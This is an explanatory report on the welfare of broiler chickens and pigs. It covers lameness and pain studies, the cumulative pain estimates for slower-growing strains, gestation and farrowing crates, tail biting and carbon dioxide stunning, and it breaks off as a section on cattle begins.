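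*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), by Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, is the largest survey of the results on working farms. Trained veterinarians visited 176 British flocks about three days before slaughter and scored how at least 250 birds in each flock walked. They returned to some flocks after thinning, and scored about 51,000 birds in all. The flocks belonged to five companies that together produced more than half of Britain's broilers.

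The veterinarians gave each bird a gait score from 0, for a normal walk, to 5, for a bird that could not stand. A bird with a score of 3 has an obvious defect that affects its ability to move, and one with a score of 4 takes only a couple of steps when driven forward, then sits down.

At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent of the birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3 per cent scored 4 or 5. Only 2.2 per cent walked normally. The true national figures were probably worse, because two large companies declined to take part and the sample included too few birds from flocks that farmers had already thinned. Birds in those flocks tend to walk less well.

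Knowles and colleagues also looked for farm practices associated with better walking. A flock's average gait score was 0.048 points worse for each additional day of age and 0.079 points better for each additional hour of darkness. Flocks fed whole wheat or dusty, broken pellets also walked better, probably because birds ate or digested these feeds more slowly. Most of these factors affect how fast or how long a bird grows. A survey can't prove that any one of them affects lameness, but their common link to growth makes a coincidence unlikely.

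Crowding had a smaller effect than breed. Replacing one of the two main breeds with the other would have improved the average score by 0.24 points. To get the same improvement from extra space, a farmer would have had to cut stocking density by 18.5 kilograms per square metre.

Flocks varied a great deal. On first visits, 8.5 per cent of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with 23 to 30 per cent at the other four. This suggests that farmers can prevent some lameness without changing the birds' genetics. The survey is old, and companies have since given leg health more weight in breeding. But *In pursuit of a better broiler* (Santos, Widowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that later surveys still found moderate to severe walking problems in about 14 to 30 per cent of fast-growing birds.

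### Whether lameness hurts

A bird can walk badly because of its body shape, without being in pain. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) tested whether lame broilers are in pain. They taught lame and healthy birds to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing the anti-inflammatory painkiller carprofen. When offered both feeds at once, the lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of drugged feed it chose.

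This is stronger evidence of pain than a limp, because it suggests that the lame birds felt better after eating the drug and acted on the difference. However, Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016) note in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance in mobility tests* that Siegel and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in 2011 and did not. The experiment is the best known on broiler pain and is often cited, but the failed replication makes its result less certain.

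Other tests measure how lame birds move after a dose of painkiller. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, healthy birds took about 11 seconds to complete an obstacle course. Lame birds took about 34 seconds, or 18 if they had received the painkiller carprofen.

Hothersall and colleagues got mixed results from two further tests. When they stood birds in shallow water, which chickens dislike sitting in, lame birds stayed on their feet longer if given carprofen or meloxicam, another anti-inflammatory drug. But neither drug made lame birds cross a low barrier between their food and water more often. In five hours, lame birds crossed it about 4 times on meloxicam and about 3 times on saline, a difference that could be due to chance. Healthy birds crossed about 14 times.

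Anti-inflammatory drugs also reduce swelling, so a lame bird might walk better on them even if it had felt no pain. The researchers therefore tried butorphanol, an opioid that relieves pain without affecting inflammation, but it did not make birds stand for longer and seemed to make them sleepy. Several kinds of evidence still suggest that many birds with a score of 3 or more are in pain, but how much pain a bird with a given score feels is much less certain.

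### Heart failure and skin burns

Growing muscle needs oxygen, so the heart of a fast-growing broiler has to pump more blood through the lungs. A bird's lungs are fairly rigid, and their blood vessels may be too small to carry the extra flow. Pressure then builds in the vessels, and the right side of the heart thickens, stretches and may fail. Blood backs up in the liver, which leaks fluid into the belly. This condition, called ascites, kills some birds slowly. Others appear healthy until they die suddenly of heart trouble. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* points out that fast growth raises the risk of heart failure but does not make it inevitable.

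AL-Saeedi and colleagues looked for such damage in 2,508 broilers that had died or been put down after the first week of life on eight Danish farms. About 81 per cent had signs of circulatory collapse, though these birds often had other possible causes of death too. The proportion is high because it covers only dead birds. About 2 per cent of each flock died between the first week and slaughter.

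Contact dermatitis is the name for skin burns that chickens get from their litter, including footpad dermatitis and hock burn. Heavy, lame birds sit for much of the day with their feet, hocks and breasts on damp litter full of droppings. Moisture softens the skin, and chemicals in the litter inflame it. Mild cases leave discoloured patches, and severe cases cause open sores.

Heavy birds sit more and produce more droppings, but dry litter can protect even a fast-growing flock from footpad dermatitis. Santos and colleagues raised 14 strains, two of them conventional, in identical pens. At about 3.2 kilograms, the conventional birds had more footpad dermatitis than any slower-growing group. But the litter was wet in every group from the fourth week, and the researchers thought this contributed more to the dermatitis than growth rate did.

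### Comparing fast and slower strains

Researchers can use slower-growing strains to separate the effects of genes from those of housing. Nicol and colleagues searched twenty years of research and found 63 usable papers that compared strains. They combined the results of the most comparable papers, leaving out strains that gained less than 40 grams a day.

Fast-growing birds did worse on all three measures in the combined analysis. They died at 1.69 to 2.16 times the rate of slower-growing birds, and contact dermatitis affected 15 to 25 per cent more of them. Their average gait score was 0.65 points worse.

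The death rate is the risk over a given period, and slower-growing birds live longer, so the ratio of death rates overstates how much more likely fast-growing birds are to die before slaughter. If a fast-growing bird lives for 42 days and a slower-growing one for 56, each with a constant daily risk, the fast-growing bird is 1.69 × 42 ÷ 56, or about 1.3, times as likely to die before slaughter at the low end of the range, and about 1.6 times as likely at the high end.

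Nicol and colleagues devote much of their review to the difficulty of comparing fast- and slower-growing strains. At the same age, the slower-growing birds are lighter, which makes them look healthier because most leg and heart problems increase with weight. Comparing the strains at the same weight, when the slower-growing birds are older, is usually fairer. But a single inspection near slaughter can't show how long a bird has been lame, and it misses birds that died young and problems that healed. The studies also used different diets, stocking densities and scales for scoring skin damage.

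Slower-growing chickens don't necessarily have more varied lives in the barn. They were more active than fast-growing birds, but other differences in behaviour were inconsistent, and in many of the studies neither type dustbathed at all. Differences in health are better established than differences in behaviour.

The averages don't hold everywhere. Santos and colleagues tested how long birds stood in water at a body weight of about 2.1 kilograms. Conventional birds stood as long as the slowest-growing group, and longer than one of the faster-growing groups among the slower strains. Leg strength depended on weight and growth rate together.

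The Danish study found no significant difference in overall mortality between Ross 308 and Rustic Gold, a slower-growing strain. Among the birds that died, about 34 per cent of the Ross 308 and 20 per cent of the Rustic Gold had enlarged hearts, but Rustic Gold had more kidney disease. The two strains lived on different farms, so better care on one set of farms could have hidden a difference in mortality. The result suggests that slower-growing birds may not die less often on every farm, but it does not outweigh the combined evidence of many studies.

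### EFSA's advice on growth and space

In *Welfare of broilers on farm*, Nielsen and colleagues recommended limiting growth to 50 grams a day and stocking density to 11 kilograms per square metre. Conventional strains grow much faster than that. The recommended density is about a third of the basic Danish limit and far below the 30 kilograms allowed under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that some food companies have pledged to meet. It would mean four or five birds of 2.5 kilograms per square metre, instead of 17 at the densest Danish level.

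The panel used two methods to arrive at 11 kilograms per square metre. It asked experts to estimate how crowding affects footpad dermatitis and the share of time birds spend walking. It also modelled the space broilers need for nine kinds of behaviour to estimate how many could fit without getting in each other's way. The panel was between 66 and 100 per cent certain that welfare worsens above this density.

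The British lameness survey found only a weak effect of crowding. But even its least crowded flock was kept at 15.9 kilograms per square metre, above the panel's proposed limit, so the survey can't show whether that limit is right. The limit covers skin damage and behaviour as well as walking. EFSA acknowledges remaining uncertainty about stocking density, group size, and gases and dust in barns.

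The panel also advised farmers to keep litter dry and ammonia below 15 parts per million, and to give birds raised platforms and a covered veranda from two weeks of age. These recommendations concern what the birds need, and EFSA cannot make them law.

### How researchers estimate cumulative pain

Gait scores, deaths and skin sores are measured on different scales, so they are hard to add up. A slower-growing bird might be healthier on any given day but suffer more in total because it lives two weeks longer. The Welfare Footprint Institute tries to solve both problems by converting each condition into hours of pain. It uses the word "pain" for any unpleasant state, including fear, frustration and hunger.

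Researchers sort the hours of pain into four intensities. Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time. Hurtful pain disrupts an animal's routine and makes it harder to enjoy things, though the animal can still function. Disabling pain prevents most activity and enjoyment. Excruciating pain is so intense that many people would rather die than endure it.

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a group of animals and a condition, such as lameness in conventional broilers.
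2. Divide the condition into stages, for example a mild limp and then severe lameness.
3. Estimate how many waking hours each stage lasts, and what share of that time the animal spends at each intensity of pain.
4. Estimate the prevalence, which is the proportion of animals that have the condition.
5. Multiply these figures and add up the stages.

For one condition and one intensity, the result is:

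hours for the average animal = prevalence × sum over stages of (hours in the stage × share at that intensity)

Suppose, using numbers invented to show the arithmetic, that 30 per cent of broilers go lame. Each lame bird limps mildly for 100 waking hours, 10 per cent of them in disabling pain, and is then severely lame for 50 hours, 60 per cent of them in disabling pain. A lame bird is therefore in disabling pain for 10 + 30 = 40 hours. The average across the whole flock, including the 70 per cent that don't go lame, is 0.3 × 40 = 12 hours per bird.

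Researchers rarely know the exact durations and prevalences, so they enter a range for each one. A computer then repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, if the ranges were wide enough.

### The estimate for slower-growing birds

The Institute compared a conventional bird that reaches 2.5 kilograms at 42 days with a slower-growing bird, raised to Better Chicken Commitment standards, that reaches the same weight at about 56 days. It included lameness, heart and lung problems, heat stress and frustrated behaviour. The table gives its estimate of how much pain the change would prevent per bird. The last column gives the total pain for a conventional bird, calculated from the Institute's percentages.

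| Intensity | Pain prevented per bird | Range | Reduction | Implied conventional total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 79 hours | −99 to 260 hours | 24% | about 330 hours |
| Disabling | 33 hours | 13 to 53 hours | 66% | 50 hours |
| Excruciating | 25 seconds | 5 to 45 seconds | 78% | about 32 seconds |

Slower-growing chickens live longer but still spend less time in disabling pain. They spend 17 hours in such pain over 56 days, or less than 20 minutes a day, compared with 50 hours over 42 days, or about 70 minutes a day, for faster-growing chickens. The main reason is that slower-growing chickens go lame less often and, the Institute assumes, later in life.

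The estimate for hurtful pain is much weaker, and its range includes the possibility that slower-growing birds have more of it than conventional ones. Slower-growing birds also have slightly more annoying pain, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*, probably because they live longer and minor discomforts last throughout their lives.

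The Institute's totals are a poor guide to what share of its life a broiler spends in pain, because the Institute adds up the hours from different conditions as though they never overlapped. If a lame bird is also too hot, the same hour can count twice. Our World in Data counts about 17 waking hours a day, or 714 in a 42-day life, and the totals for conventional broilers would make 380 of those hours hurtful or disabling. The totals are more useful for comparing one way of raising broilers with another.

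The Institute calls its figure of 33 hours a minimum because it left out infections, muscle damage and contact dermatitis, which are all more common in fast-growing birds. This is a fair reason to expect a larger benefit, but missing data could move the figure either way. When the Institute made the estimate, nobody had published gait scores for slower-growing strains on commercial farms, and little research had followed individual birds to learn when lameness begins.

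### A test of the method by other scientists

Two people can read the same research and disagree about how much lameness hurts. In *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, William McAuliffe, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tested how much such disagreements matter. He recruited three chicken welfare scientists who had never used the method. Each independently repeated four of the Institute's estimates, using only the research the Institute had cited.

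McAuliffe chose the four at random from the Institute's two books on chickens. Two concerned laying hens: a long-lasting abdominal infection, and bones broken when workers remove hens from the barn. The other two concerned broilers: fatal electrocution at slaughter, and heat stress in slower-growing birds.

He measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the length of the overlap between two scientists' ranges divided by the total length they cover together. For example, ranges of 10 to 20 hours and 15 to 30 hours share 5 hours out of 20, so their coefficient is 0.25. Identical ranges score 1.

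Average overlap was below 0.5, except where everyone agreed or three people disagreed with the fourth. A value inside one person's 95 per cent range was therefore more likely than not to fall outside another's. McAuliffe took the low overlap as a sign of overprecision, meaning that the ranges were too narrow for the evidence. Ranges that reflected how little the scientists knew would have overlapped more. Low overlap was less worrying where the amounts were small, as with electrocution, where the scientists disagreed about seconds.

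The scientists agreed more about the intensity of pain from sudden injuries than from long-lasting conditions. Heat stress in broilers seemed the hardest of the four cases to judge. In three of the four, the Institute's estimate of total time in pain was lower than the other scientists' estimates, which supports its claim to be cautious. But one of those three was heat stress in slower-growing birds, where a low estimate makes the slower-growing strains look better and could reflect a bias towards the reform that the Institute recommends. It could also reflect the same caution, and McAuliffe's test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

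His study covered only four conditions, leaving out lameness, the most important one for the average broiler, and did not test the comparison behind the 33-hour estimate. Still, the real uncertainty is probably wider than 13 to 53 hours, and a wider range might include a very small benefit. There is reason to expect some benefit because slower-growing birds also walk better and have fewer skin sores in studies that don't use the pain scale. Rethink Priorities recommends training scientists to judge their own uncertainty and pooling estimates from several of them, and the Institute says it now combines independent estimates.

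### The hunger of broiler breeders

Broilers can eat as much as they like, but farmers ration feed for the birds' parents, which carry the same genes for appetite and growth. If the parents ate freely, they would become obese, many would die early, and the survivors would be less fertile. Some farmers feed the parents only every second day, according to Our World in Data.

Breeding broilers to grow faster also increases their parents' appetite and potential for growth, so farmers have to restrict the parents' feed further to keep them at a weight at which they can breed. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, the body fat of broiler breeders has fallen by about half in 30 years. Tighter feed restriction and selection for leaner meat both contributed.

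The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that hunger causes a female breeder from a fast-growing strain at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain and 4,170 hours of hurtful pain over her life. If she lives for about 64 weeks, together these average nearly 14 hours a day. This would make hunger the largest source of physical pain in any chicken's life, but the estimate depends on a judgement about how bad constant hunger feels. The Institute calls for experiments that measure how hard breeders will work for food.

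Breeding hens are few compared with broilers, but each spends so many hours in pain that they still affect the total. One hen produces about 140 chicks, so her 2,000 hours of disabling pain come to about 14 hours for each broiler. The Institute expects slower-growing strains to spare each hen about 1,800 of those hours, or about 13 per broiler, in addition to the 33 hours it estimates they would spare the broiler itself.

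Whether raising slower-growing broilers reduces hunger among their parents depends on the parents' breeds. Many slower-growing broilers have a conventional father and a slower-growing mother. The mother can eat more freely, but the father still carries the genes that lead farmers to restrict his feed. In other crosses, such as Cobb with Sasso, parents can still be severely hungry even though the broilers grow more slowly.

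Breeding chickens have other problems besides hunger. Many European hatcheries trim chicks' beaks or cut off parts of males' toes to stop the birds from injuring each other. Selection for frequent mating has also produced males that wound hens, which often cannot avoid them. Companies keep some of the older generations of breeding stock in bare individual cages. Nielsen and colleagues recommended ending the mutilations, cages and feed restriction, but EFSA found little research on how farmers could stop restricting feed while keeping fast-growing strains.

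## Pigs

A pig raised for meat lives about four times as long as a broiler. Fast growth contributes to lameness and heat stress in pigs too, but more of their problems come from how farmers house and handle them. Breeding sows live for two or three years, and many spend much of that time in crates where they can't turn around.

### The life of a fattening pig

Breeders have selected sows for large litters, so a sow often has more piglets than working teats. Within days each piglet settles on one teat, the unused teats dry up, and the piglets fight over the rest. Their sharp teeth can cut each other's faces, so some farmers clip or grind the teeth. Farmers move surplus piglets to sows with smaller litters, or raise them on artificial milk without a sow.

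Workers also cut off part of most piglets' tails, to discourage other pigs from biting them later. In many countries they castrate the males as well, because the meat of some mature males has an unpleasant smell called boar taint. In *Welfare of pigs on farm*, an EFSA panel (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) was at least 90 per cent certain that castration without anaesthetic hurts at any age, and thought that no available drug fully relieves the pain when used alone. The panel preferred a vaccine that suppresses sexual development, usually given in two doses. It ranked leaving the males intact second, because they mount and injure other pigs more.

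Free-ranging sows wean their young gradually, and suckling ends when the piglets are 13 to 17 weeks old. Most farms wean piglets in a single day. EU law sets a minimum weaning age of 28 days, or 21 if the piglets move into specially cleaned housing, and national averages range from 23 to 34 days. A sow doesn't normally come into heat while she is nursing, so early weaning lets the farmer breed her again sooner.

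Newly weaned piglets lose their mother, her milk and their pen at once, and farmers often mix them with unfamiliar piglets. A piglet weaned at three weeks has eaten little solid food, and some take several days to start eating enough. Meanwhile, the gut lining deteriorates and infections become more likely. Some piglets rub their snouts against other piglets' bellies for long periods, much as they would massage an udder. The EFSA panel concluded that piglets benefit from weaning at 28 days instead of 21. It found little evidence of further benefit from weaning later, but the data on later weaning are very limited.

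From about ten weeks, most pigs live in groups in indoor pens, often on concrete slats that let droppings fall into a pit. In 2018 fattening pigs in the EU gained an average of 829 grams a day, up from 760 grams in 2010. Most go to slaughter between 5 and 6.5 months, often at 110 to 123 kilograms. Italian producers of speciality hams keep their pigs longer, to about 170 kilograms.

Pigs can live for about 20 years on average and 27 at most, according to *A Pilot Study on the Effects of Sweet Potato Petiole and Leaf*, a study of ageing in very small pigs. The average may be too high for heavy farm breeds, since the oldest pigs in earlier reports on ageing were around ten. A pig killed at six months has lived 2.5 per cent of a 20-year lifespan, or 5 per cent of a 10-year one.

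### The life of a breeding sow

Farmers first inseminate a young sow, or gilt, at about six to eight months old. Pregnancy lasts about 116 days. If she nurses for 28 days and comes into heat 6 days after weaning, the cycle takes 150 days, and she has about 2.4 litters a year.

Sows in studies from the EU and Japan lived for 992 to 1,088 days on average, or just under three years, according to *Farm data analysis for lifetime performance components of sows and their predictors*. Newer figures suggest shorter lives. Spanish farmers culled sows after an average of 3.9 litters in 2023, about 0.6 fewer than ten years earlier, according to *Evolution of Sow Productivity and Evaluation Parameters*. A sow that has her first litter at 11 months and is culled after weaning her fourth lives a little over two years. Sows' fertility normally starts to decline only after six or seven litters, according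 to *Current Animal Model Systems for Ovarian Aging Research*, but farmers remove many sows earlier because the animals fail to become pregnant, go lame or fall ill.

More sows are also dying on farms. In the United States, annual sow mortality rose from 8 per cent in 2012 to 20.5 per cent in 2023, according to *Factors associated with gilt retention in breeding herds under one production system*. *Herd-, sow-, parity- and service-level risk factors for sow mortality* reports a rise from 5.2 per cent in 2019 to 9.7 per cent in 2024 in a separate set of 16 herds. Of the 76,607 sows that left those herds during the study, about 28 per cent died or had to be put down. Nearly half of those found dead were recorded only as sudden deaths.

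Warthogs, wild relatives of the pig, can reach 17 years but live for less than three on average, according to *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*. That is close to the average lifespan of a breeding sow, but the comparison makes farmed pigs seem longer-lived than they are. Unlike the warthog average, the sow average leaves out animals that died before they were old enough to breed. Fattening pigs die much younger than the average warthog.

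### Crates during pregnancy

A gestation crate is a stall slightly larger than the sow, with room to stand up and lie down. Farmers use these crates mainly because unfamiliar sows fight. Farmers also ration the feed of pregnant sows to keep them from getting too fat, and hungry sows compete for it. With a stall for each sow, farmers can make sure timid sows get their share and can easily check each animal's health.

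Sows kept in groups fight. Losers get scratches and leg injuries, and sows competing for feed bite each other's vulvas. Farmers can reduce the harm by mixing sows in roomy pens and improving how they feed them. Nielsen and colleagues thought it more likely than not that sows grouped straight after weaning give birth as often as sows kept in stalls throughout pregnancy. Grouping sows between 8 and 21 days after insemination seemed to cause some pregnancies to fail, so the panel recommended grouping them at weaning.

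Cleaner floors and bedding can make a crate more comfortable to lie in, but the panel saw no way to restore a sow's freedom to move and explore except to take her out of it.

EU farmers must keep sows in groups from four weeks after insemination until a week before the expected birth. This covers 81 days of the 150-day cycle above. In EU countries without stricter laws, a farmer could still keep the sow in crates for the other 69 days, or 46 per cent of the time. Where farmers may use crates throughout pregnancy and nursing, a sow can spend almost her whole adult life in them.

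### Farrowing crates and crushed piglets

About a week before a sow gives birth, or farrows, workers move her to a farrowing crate. Bars hold her in place while the piglets move around her.

In large natural enclosures, a domestic sow leaves her group a day or two before farrowing and walks far outside her usual range to look for a nest site. She starts building the nest about 16 to 20 hours before the birth. Hormones trigger the behaviour, so a crated sow tries to build even with no materials and no room to turn. Many sows repeatedly bite or rub the bars. A crated sow also can't approach her piglets freely or leave her lying area to defecate, and shoulder sores are common, according to *Freedom to Move*.

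Farrowing crates are designed to stop sows from crushing their piglets. A sow may weigh 200 times as much as a newborn piglet and can kill one by lying on it. Early designers hoped that crates would keep deaths before weaning as low as 10 per cent and protect workers from aggressive sows.

*Impact of Non-Confinement Accommodation on Farrowing Performance* (Glencorse, Plush and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 publications that compared crates with pens, covering 4,385 litters. Piglets in pens were 14 per cent more likely to die before weaning. If 14 in every 100 piglets died in crates, about 16 in every 100 would die in pens, or one extra death for every three or four litters of 14.

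Piglet deaths were higher in pens in 56 per cent of the publications that reported them, and higher in crates in 40 per cent. Many trials were small, and differences in pen size did not explain the variation in results. Sows weaned almost the same number of piglets per litter in both systems, 9.7 in crates and 9.8 in pens, but only 15 comparisons reported this.

Nielsen and colleagues found that the size of the pen affects how many piglets die. They estimated that 14 per cent of live-born piglets die in permanent crates. In small pens designed for temporary crating, 18 per cent die if the farmer never confines the sow. The death rate falls to the same level as in crates if the farmer confines her for the first seven days, or if a permanent pen gives her at least 6.6 square metres. With only 4 square metres, the death rate would be 1.42 times the rate in crates. These estimates have wide margins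 of error, and the 6.6 figure could be anywhere between 4.5 and 9.8.

Two newer trials fit these estimates. In *Impact of Duration of Farrowing Crate Closure on Physical Indicators*, more piglets died when farmers opened the crates four days after birth, but opening them after seven days made no difference. In *Pen Versus Crate*, uncrated sows had only 3.25 square metres, about half of what the EFSA panel thought necessary, and crushed more piglets than crated sows. The excess deaths occurred only in the litters of the fattest sows.

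Most crushing happens in the first days after birth, but a conventional crate confines the sow for about five weeks. Crates save one piglet for every three or four litters, so sows spend roughly four months confined for each piglet saved. If a week of confinement works as well, most of that time does little to protect the piglets.

Breeding for large litters also contributes to the crushing that crates are meant to prevent, because it produces more underweight piglets, which sows crush more often than strong ones. The panel recommended limiting the average litter to 12 to 14 live piglets, and never more than the average number of working teats.

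### EFSA's findings on housing

The panel asked experts which harms matter most in each type of housing, judged by how severe, long-lasting and common each is. They identified 16 "highly relevant" harms across all pigs. Only one, being unable to explore and forage, applied to every category of pig. The table shows how much the rest depend on housing.

| Pig and housing | Highly relevant harms |
|---|---|
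| Pregnant sow in a crate | Restricted movement, poor rest, social stress, no exploring or foraging, prolonged hunger |
| Pregnant sow outdoors | Social stress, prolonged hunger |
| Nursing sow in a crate | Restricted movement, poor rest, social stress, no exploring or foraging, no maternal behaviour, heat stress, wounds |
| Nursing sow in a pen or outdoors | None |
| Fattening pig indoors | Restricted movement, poor rest, social stress, no exploring or foraging, lameness, wounds, lung disease |
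| Fattening pig in an outdoor paddock | None |

"None" means that no harm passed the panel's threshold, but lesser harms remain. For example, piglets born outdoors still face cold and hunger. The panel also left out the risk of epidemics such as African swine fever, which can be higher outdoors. It studied only harms, so the table doesn't show whether any of these pigs enjoy their lives. The findings rest largely on expert judgement, and the panel was 66 to 100 per cent certain of most of them.

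The panel advised farmers to replace farrowing crates with pens of at least 7.8 square metres, of which 6.6 would be available to the sow. It also advised giving sows long straw or hay for nest-building. A sow in a pen of this size would spend an estimated 2.6 per cent of the day walking, compared with 13.4 per cent if space did not restrict her, which would require about 47 square metres.

For fattening pigs, researchers calculate space with a formula that allows for body size:

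floor area in square metres = k × (weight in kilograms)^0.67

The floor space for a pig can be calculated by multiplying a constant, k, by its weight in kilograms raised to a power of about two-thirds, because the floor a body covers grows more slowly than its weight. At the legal minimum in the EU, k is roughly 0.028, which gives a 110-kilogram pig 0.65 square metres. EFSA had earlier recommended a k of 0.036 in normal temperatures, or 0.84 square metres, and 0.047 in hot weather, or 1.10 square metres, so that all the pigs can lie stretched out on their sides. The panel's estimates imply that pigs bite tails about half as much at 0.84 square metres as at the legal minimum, and about a sixth as much at 1.10. It recommended more space than the law requires but found no point beyond which extra space stops helping.

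### What pigs will work for

Pigs search for food by digging in the ground with their snouts, which is called rooting. Most farms feed them a complete diet, so they no longer need to root. Researchers have studied whether pigs still want to.

Preference tests can measure how much pigs value a reward by making them press a panel for it and then increasing the number of presses required. In Matthews and Ladewig (1994), *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, pigs had to press between 1 and 30 times for each reward of food, contact with another pig, or the sight of a door opening. Elasticity of demand is the percentage change in how much of a reward an animal takes divided by the percentage change in the number of presses required. Demand for food was the least elastic, meaning that pigs kept working for it as the required number of presses rose. Demand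 for the opening door fell fastest.

A related experiment offered pigs two rooting materials at a time. One always required 24 presses, while the other required between 8 and 40. If a pig takes equal amounts of carrots and sand only when the carrots require more presses, it values the carrots more. The pigs preferred carrots to sand, and sand containing carrots to plain sand. But they were indifferent between carrots alone and carrots in sand, so this doesn't show that they valued digging for the carrots as well as eating them.

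*Why do pigs root and in what will they root* (Studnitz, Jensen and Pedersen, 2007) reviewed a wider range of evidence, including studies of what pigs do with different materials. It concluded that the best materials hold a pig's attention for a long time. These materials are complex, and pigs can move them, change them and break them up to find scattered food. A chain or a hard plastic toy has few of these qualities.

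*The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals* (Jensen, Pedersen and Ladewig, 2004) reports that critics think the setting of these tests is too artificial, so a pig's choices there may not match what it would want in its own pen. The tests also don't show how much of a material is enough, and Lopez et al. (2024) note that nobody yet knows how much straw would satisfy a pig's motivation to root.

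### How bare pens affect pigs' mood

Douglas, Bateson and colleagues (2012) gave ten young female pigs a judgement-bias test, which gauges mood by whether an animal responds to an ambiguous signal as if it expected something good. The pigs lived in either enriched or barren pens and later switched to the other kind.

The pigs responded more optimistically when they lived in enriched pens. Those that moved from an enriched pen to a barren one reacted more negatively to the barren pen than pigs that had never lived in an enriched one. This suggests that a pig's mood depends partly on what it is used to. A pig that has always lived in a barren pen could therefore seem less distressed by it than a pig that has just arrived, but that would not mean it is well off.

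Ten pigs is a small sample, and later results are mixed. *Mood and personality interact to determine cognitive biases in pigs* (Asher, Friel and colleagues, 2016) found that housing changed the responses of "reactive" pigs, which are more sensitive to their surroundings, but not those of bolder, "proactive" pigs. The proactive pigs were more optimistic in either kind of pen. *Cognitive tasks as measures of pig welfare*, a review of such experiments, lists several that found no effect, including one on crowding with 40 pigs and two on isolation or restraint. Together, these tests give some reason to think that barren pens lower many pigs' mood, but they can't show how unhappy the pigs are.

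### Tail biting

Tail biting is one of the clearest signs that something is wrong in a pen. In the most common form, a pig with nothing to root in chews on whatever is available, including other pigs' tails. This does little damage at first, but *Interactive Rooting Towers and Behavioural Observations as Strategies to Reduce Tail Biting* describes how, once a tail bleeds, the taste of blood attracts more biting, and a pig can lose its whole tail. The wounds can become infected.

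Bare pens, crowding, poor ventilation, illness and a badly balanced diet all raise the risk of tail biting, and some outbreaks are hard to predict. But providing straw alone greatly reduces the risk, which supports the view that much tail biting is misdirected rooting.

*Can straw based enrichment treat tail biting in pigs?* describes a trial with 1,624 fattening pigs from one herd. Researchers randomly assigned each pen docked or undocked pigs, 150 grams of straw per pig per day or none, and a larger or smaller amount of space per pig. Observers checked the tails three times a week. Straw cut the risk of a tail injury by more than half, and docking cut it by more than three-quarters, according to *Phasing out pig tail docking in the EU*. Undocked pigs with straw and 1.2 square metres each had no more injuries than docked pigs with 0.72 square metres and no straw.

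Farmers can prevent most tail-biting injuries either by improving the pen or by removing much of the tail. Docking reduces visible wounds but leaves bored or frustrated pigs in the same conditions, without giving them anything to root in. An inspector who counts bitten tails at the slaughterhouse will therefore overrate the welfare of docked pigs from a bare pen. This matters because Nielsen and colleagues consider tail wounds one of the most useful signs of how pigs fared on the farm.

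Docking does not prevent all tail wounds. In a British survey cited in *Save the pig tail*, 2.4 per cent of docked pigs and 8.5 per cent of undocked pigs had bitten tails. In a second survey, which included milder damage, 58 per cent of nearly 37,000 pigs had some sign of tail damage, though only 1 per cent had severe wounds. Over 99 per cent of these pigs were docked.

Docking still spares many pigs a painful injury, and a farmer who stopped docking but changed nothing else would probably have more wounded pigs. EU law forbids routine docking and requires farmers to fix the underlying conditions first, but 90 to 95 per cent of pigs in the EU still have docked tails. Straw costs money and can block the slatted floors and pipes that carry away slurry. Farmers in Sweden and Norway have kept undocked pigs for years, and between 1 and 7 per cent of their pigs have tail wounds at slaughter, depending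 on the scoring method. The EFSA panel was at least 90 per cent certain that farmers with good housing and management don't need to dock.

### Carbon dioxide stunning

Carbon dioxide is the most common method of stunning pigs in the EU, which slaughtered 256 million of them in 2020. A machine moves a small group of pigs into a box and lowers it into a pit filled with the gas, often at a concentration of around 90 per cent. The gas stays in the pit because it is heavier than air. Breathing it makes the pigs' blood and brain fluid more acidic, which suppresses brain activity until they lose consciousness.

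Pigs stunned with carbon dioxide remain conscious for about 17 to 25 seconds, according to EFSA figures quoted in *Pig welfare and ethical considerations during abattoir stunning*. During that time the gas forms acid on the moist lining of the nose, which can be painful. It also causes air hunger, the feeling of not getting enough air, because the body detects suffocation mainly by a build-up of carbon dioxide. Pigs gasp, back away and try to escape. Some studies have found signs of aversion at concentrations as low as 15 per cent, according to *Humanely Ending the Life of Animals*.

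Slaughterhouses adopted carbon dioxide stunning partly because the main alternative, electrical stunning, has its own welfare problems. Workers usually have to separate and restrain each pig, sometimes with electric prods, and pigs find isolation stressful. Gas lets them stay in a group. It is also fast and tends to produce better meat. In 2004 EFSA concluded that carbon dioxide was not ideal for welfare and called for research into other gases, but the industry's use of carbon dioxide continued to grow.

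Researchers are mainly looking for a gas that removes oxygen without adding much carbon dioxide. The body is much less sensitive to a lack of oxygen than to a build-up of carbon dioxide, so pigs should feel less air hunger. Argon is heavier than air, so it stays in a pit, and it makes pigs unconscious in about 13 to 18 seconds. However, it costs more than carbon dioxide, and pigs still show some aversion to it. Nitrogen is harder to keep in a pit. Llonch and colleagues tested mixtures of nitrogen with 15 to 30 per cent carbon dioxide, and EFSA's *Welfare of pigs at slaughter* summarises the results. The pigs gasped and tried to escape less than in 90 per cent carbon dioxide, and did not learn to avoid the box on later visits, but they still showed more distress than pigs in ordinary air.

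Other teams have tried filling the container with nitrogen foam, which pushes out the air, or lowering the air pressure in a sealed chamber until the pigs run short of oxygen. *Responses of Pigs to Stunning with Nitrogen Filled High-Expansion Foam* describes one of the foam trials. *Animal Welfare and Meat Quality Assessment in Gas Stunning during Commercial Slaughter* compared the usual 90 per cent carbon dioxide with a mixture of 20 per cent carbon dioxide and 2 per cent oxygen under working conditions. Any replacement has to handle large numbers of pigs in groups at a price slaughterhouses will pay, and argon's cost has so far been a major obstacle to its use.

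## Beef and dairy cattle

Cattle are harder to judge as a group than broilers or pigs because their lives vary more. Many beef calves spend months on pasture with their mothers before they go to a feedlot. Many dairy cows live mainly indoors, and farms separate most dairy calves from their mothers soon after birth.

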